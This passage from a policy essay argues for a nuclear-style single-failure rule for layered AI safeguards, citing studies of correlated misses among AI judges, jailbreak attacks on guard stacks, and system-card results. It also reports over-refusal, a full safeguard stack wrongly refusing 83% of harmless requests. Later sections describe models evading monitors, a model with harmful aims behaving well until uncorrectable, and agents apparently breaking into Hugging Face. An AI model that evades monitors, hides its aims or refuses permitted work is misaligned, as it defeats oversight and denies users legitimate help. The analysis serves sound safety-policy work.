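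Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's action before the agent carries it out. Four were language models acting as judges, and the fifth was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The test set had 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
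|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time. In the beta-factor model, that is a β of nearly 50%, ten times the value assumed earlier for a pair of reactor trains. Using judges from different companies helped little. The fixed rules were slightly less accurate than either judge but helped much more because they missed different actions.

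Improving one safeguard's score did not always improve the combined result either. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule set's misses fell by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that three AI judges together had missed. The fixed rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of cases they had not been written for. No one in the study was trying to get around the safeguards, and Yang does not claim to have proved that the rules and the judges are independent.

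In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around small open models and ran automated attacks designed to get past them. Against one model, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time with no safeguards. A guard model that screened requests and answers cut the success rate to 3% by itself. Another safeguard cut it to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference.

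Alotaibi and Ahmed also came close to running a single-failure test. They first attacked all seven safeguards together. Almost nothing got through while the guard model was in place, so they removed it and attacked the other six. Wherever the results were precise enough to compare, more attacks succeeded than would be expected from testing each safeguard separately. The stack depended heavily on the guard model. The target models date from 2023, so the percentages may not apply to current products.

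### One model in several roles

Using several copies of one AI model as safeguards is like running the same program in every train of a reactor's protection system. The copies have the same weights, so a request that fools one will probably fool the others. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if one model writes, defends and tests software, a flaw may go unnoticed at all three stages.

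Experiments with AI-written programs support this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes groups of three or five programs that vote on each answer. The groups achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all the programs in a group.

Different models can also fail together if they work from the same flawed material. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile against an incoming threat. The programmers' versions often failed on the same inputs. In the new experiment, AI agents wrote 48 versions, and two or more failed together 429 times on a million test inputs, compared with about 115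 expected by chance. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Safeguards trained on the same examples of dangerous requests could likewise all miss the kinds of request that those examples leave out.

Some of the overlap comes from hard cases rather than from how the models were built. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap between AI judges, depending on how he measured it. If two judges share a blind spot because of how they were built, retraining one may help, but if the case is hard for every language model, the developer needs a different kind of check.

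### What developers publish

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* gives detailed results for the model by itself. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests, which use prompts worded to get around refusals, without the classifiers that protect the released product, and notes that this "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, measured Astra's biological abilities with the classifiers off and also assessed two versions with safeguards.

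The card also describes the other layers, including classifiers, later detection of abuse, and a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions. But OpenAI's leaders decided that these safeguards were sufficient using a full report that is internal. OpenAI published a summary that leaves out details that might help attackers. That is a fair reason for secrecy, and the NRC also keeps parts of its design-basis threat secret, but NRC staff can see those parts.

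Anthropic has described a planned design with four layers, each meant to catch misuse that earlier layers missed. The layers include access controls, classifiers that act immediately and slower monitoring. An outsider cannot tell from a description like this whether the other three layers would be enough if one failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

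### The case for a rule

A single-failure rule would make developers find out whether their safeguards are still sufficient when any one of them fails. A reviewer could ask for the table, pick a safeguard, have it switched off and check whether the rest keep the system within the limit. The rule wouldn't require anyone to estimate how often someone will invent a new jailbreak, which is at least as hard as estimating how often a large pipe will break.

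A second safeguard also helps when failures overlap. In Yang's test, adding a second AI judge halved the share of missed actions. Ron and colleagues found that having three programs vote cut the average number of failures by two-thirds, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures.

Regulators could strengthen the rule by borrowing from the NRC's policy on digital systems. The developer would have to assume that all safeguards built on the same model, or trained on the same data, fail together, and show that a different kind of safeguard, such as a set of fixed rules or a human reviewer, still works. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should measure people and AI systems together, because even an imperfect AI system can catch errors that people make through inattention or habit. The same reasoning supports using people to check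 AI, as long as they don't start approving whatever it recommends.

### An attacker and a faulty model

The main objection is that attackers look for a request that gets past every safeguard, rather than waiting for one to fail at random. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a developer cannot predict the success of such an attack from separate attacks on each safeguard, or even from how often two safeguards miss the same request. A meaningful test would remove each safeguard in turn and attack all those that remain. With four safeguards, the developer would have to run four attack campaigns and repeat them as attackers improve.

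The results would also depend on the attacker. In the same study, one filter blocked every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. The guard model that had let through 3% of attacks let through 19% when the researchers changed their method. A reviewer can confirm that a spare pump delivers enough water, but with a safeguard can confirm only that it stopped the attacks someone tried.

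Extra safeguards can make a system refuse more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, more than the 60% they had predicted from separate tests. A developer under commercial pressure might loosen every layer, and would then nominally meet the rule with several weak safeguards.

The rule fits even less well if the model itself is the danger. If a model has learned harmful aims, every copy has the same fault. One of the failure conditions Dung and Mai list is that such a model would behave well until people could no longer correct it. It could then pass a test of its behavior even with every other safeguard removed. It might also interfere with the safeguards that remain. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers told it to, but that it misbehaved less than the previous model in ordinary tests. Part of that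 monitoring relies on reading the model's reasoning, so some of the evidence comes from the model being checked.

Removing safeguards for a test can be dangerous as well. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which implies that the agents in the evaluation ran without them. A developer can test a model's behavior only by running the model, whereas engineers can test a reactor's pump while the reactor is shut down. Before switching off one safeguard to see whether the others are sufficient, the developer would need an isolated environment that does not depend on any of the safeguards.
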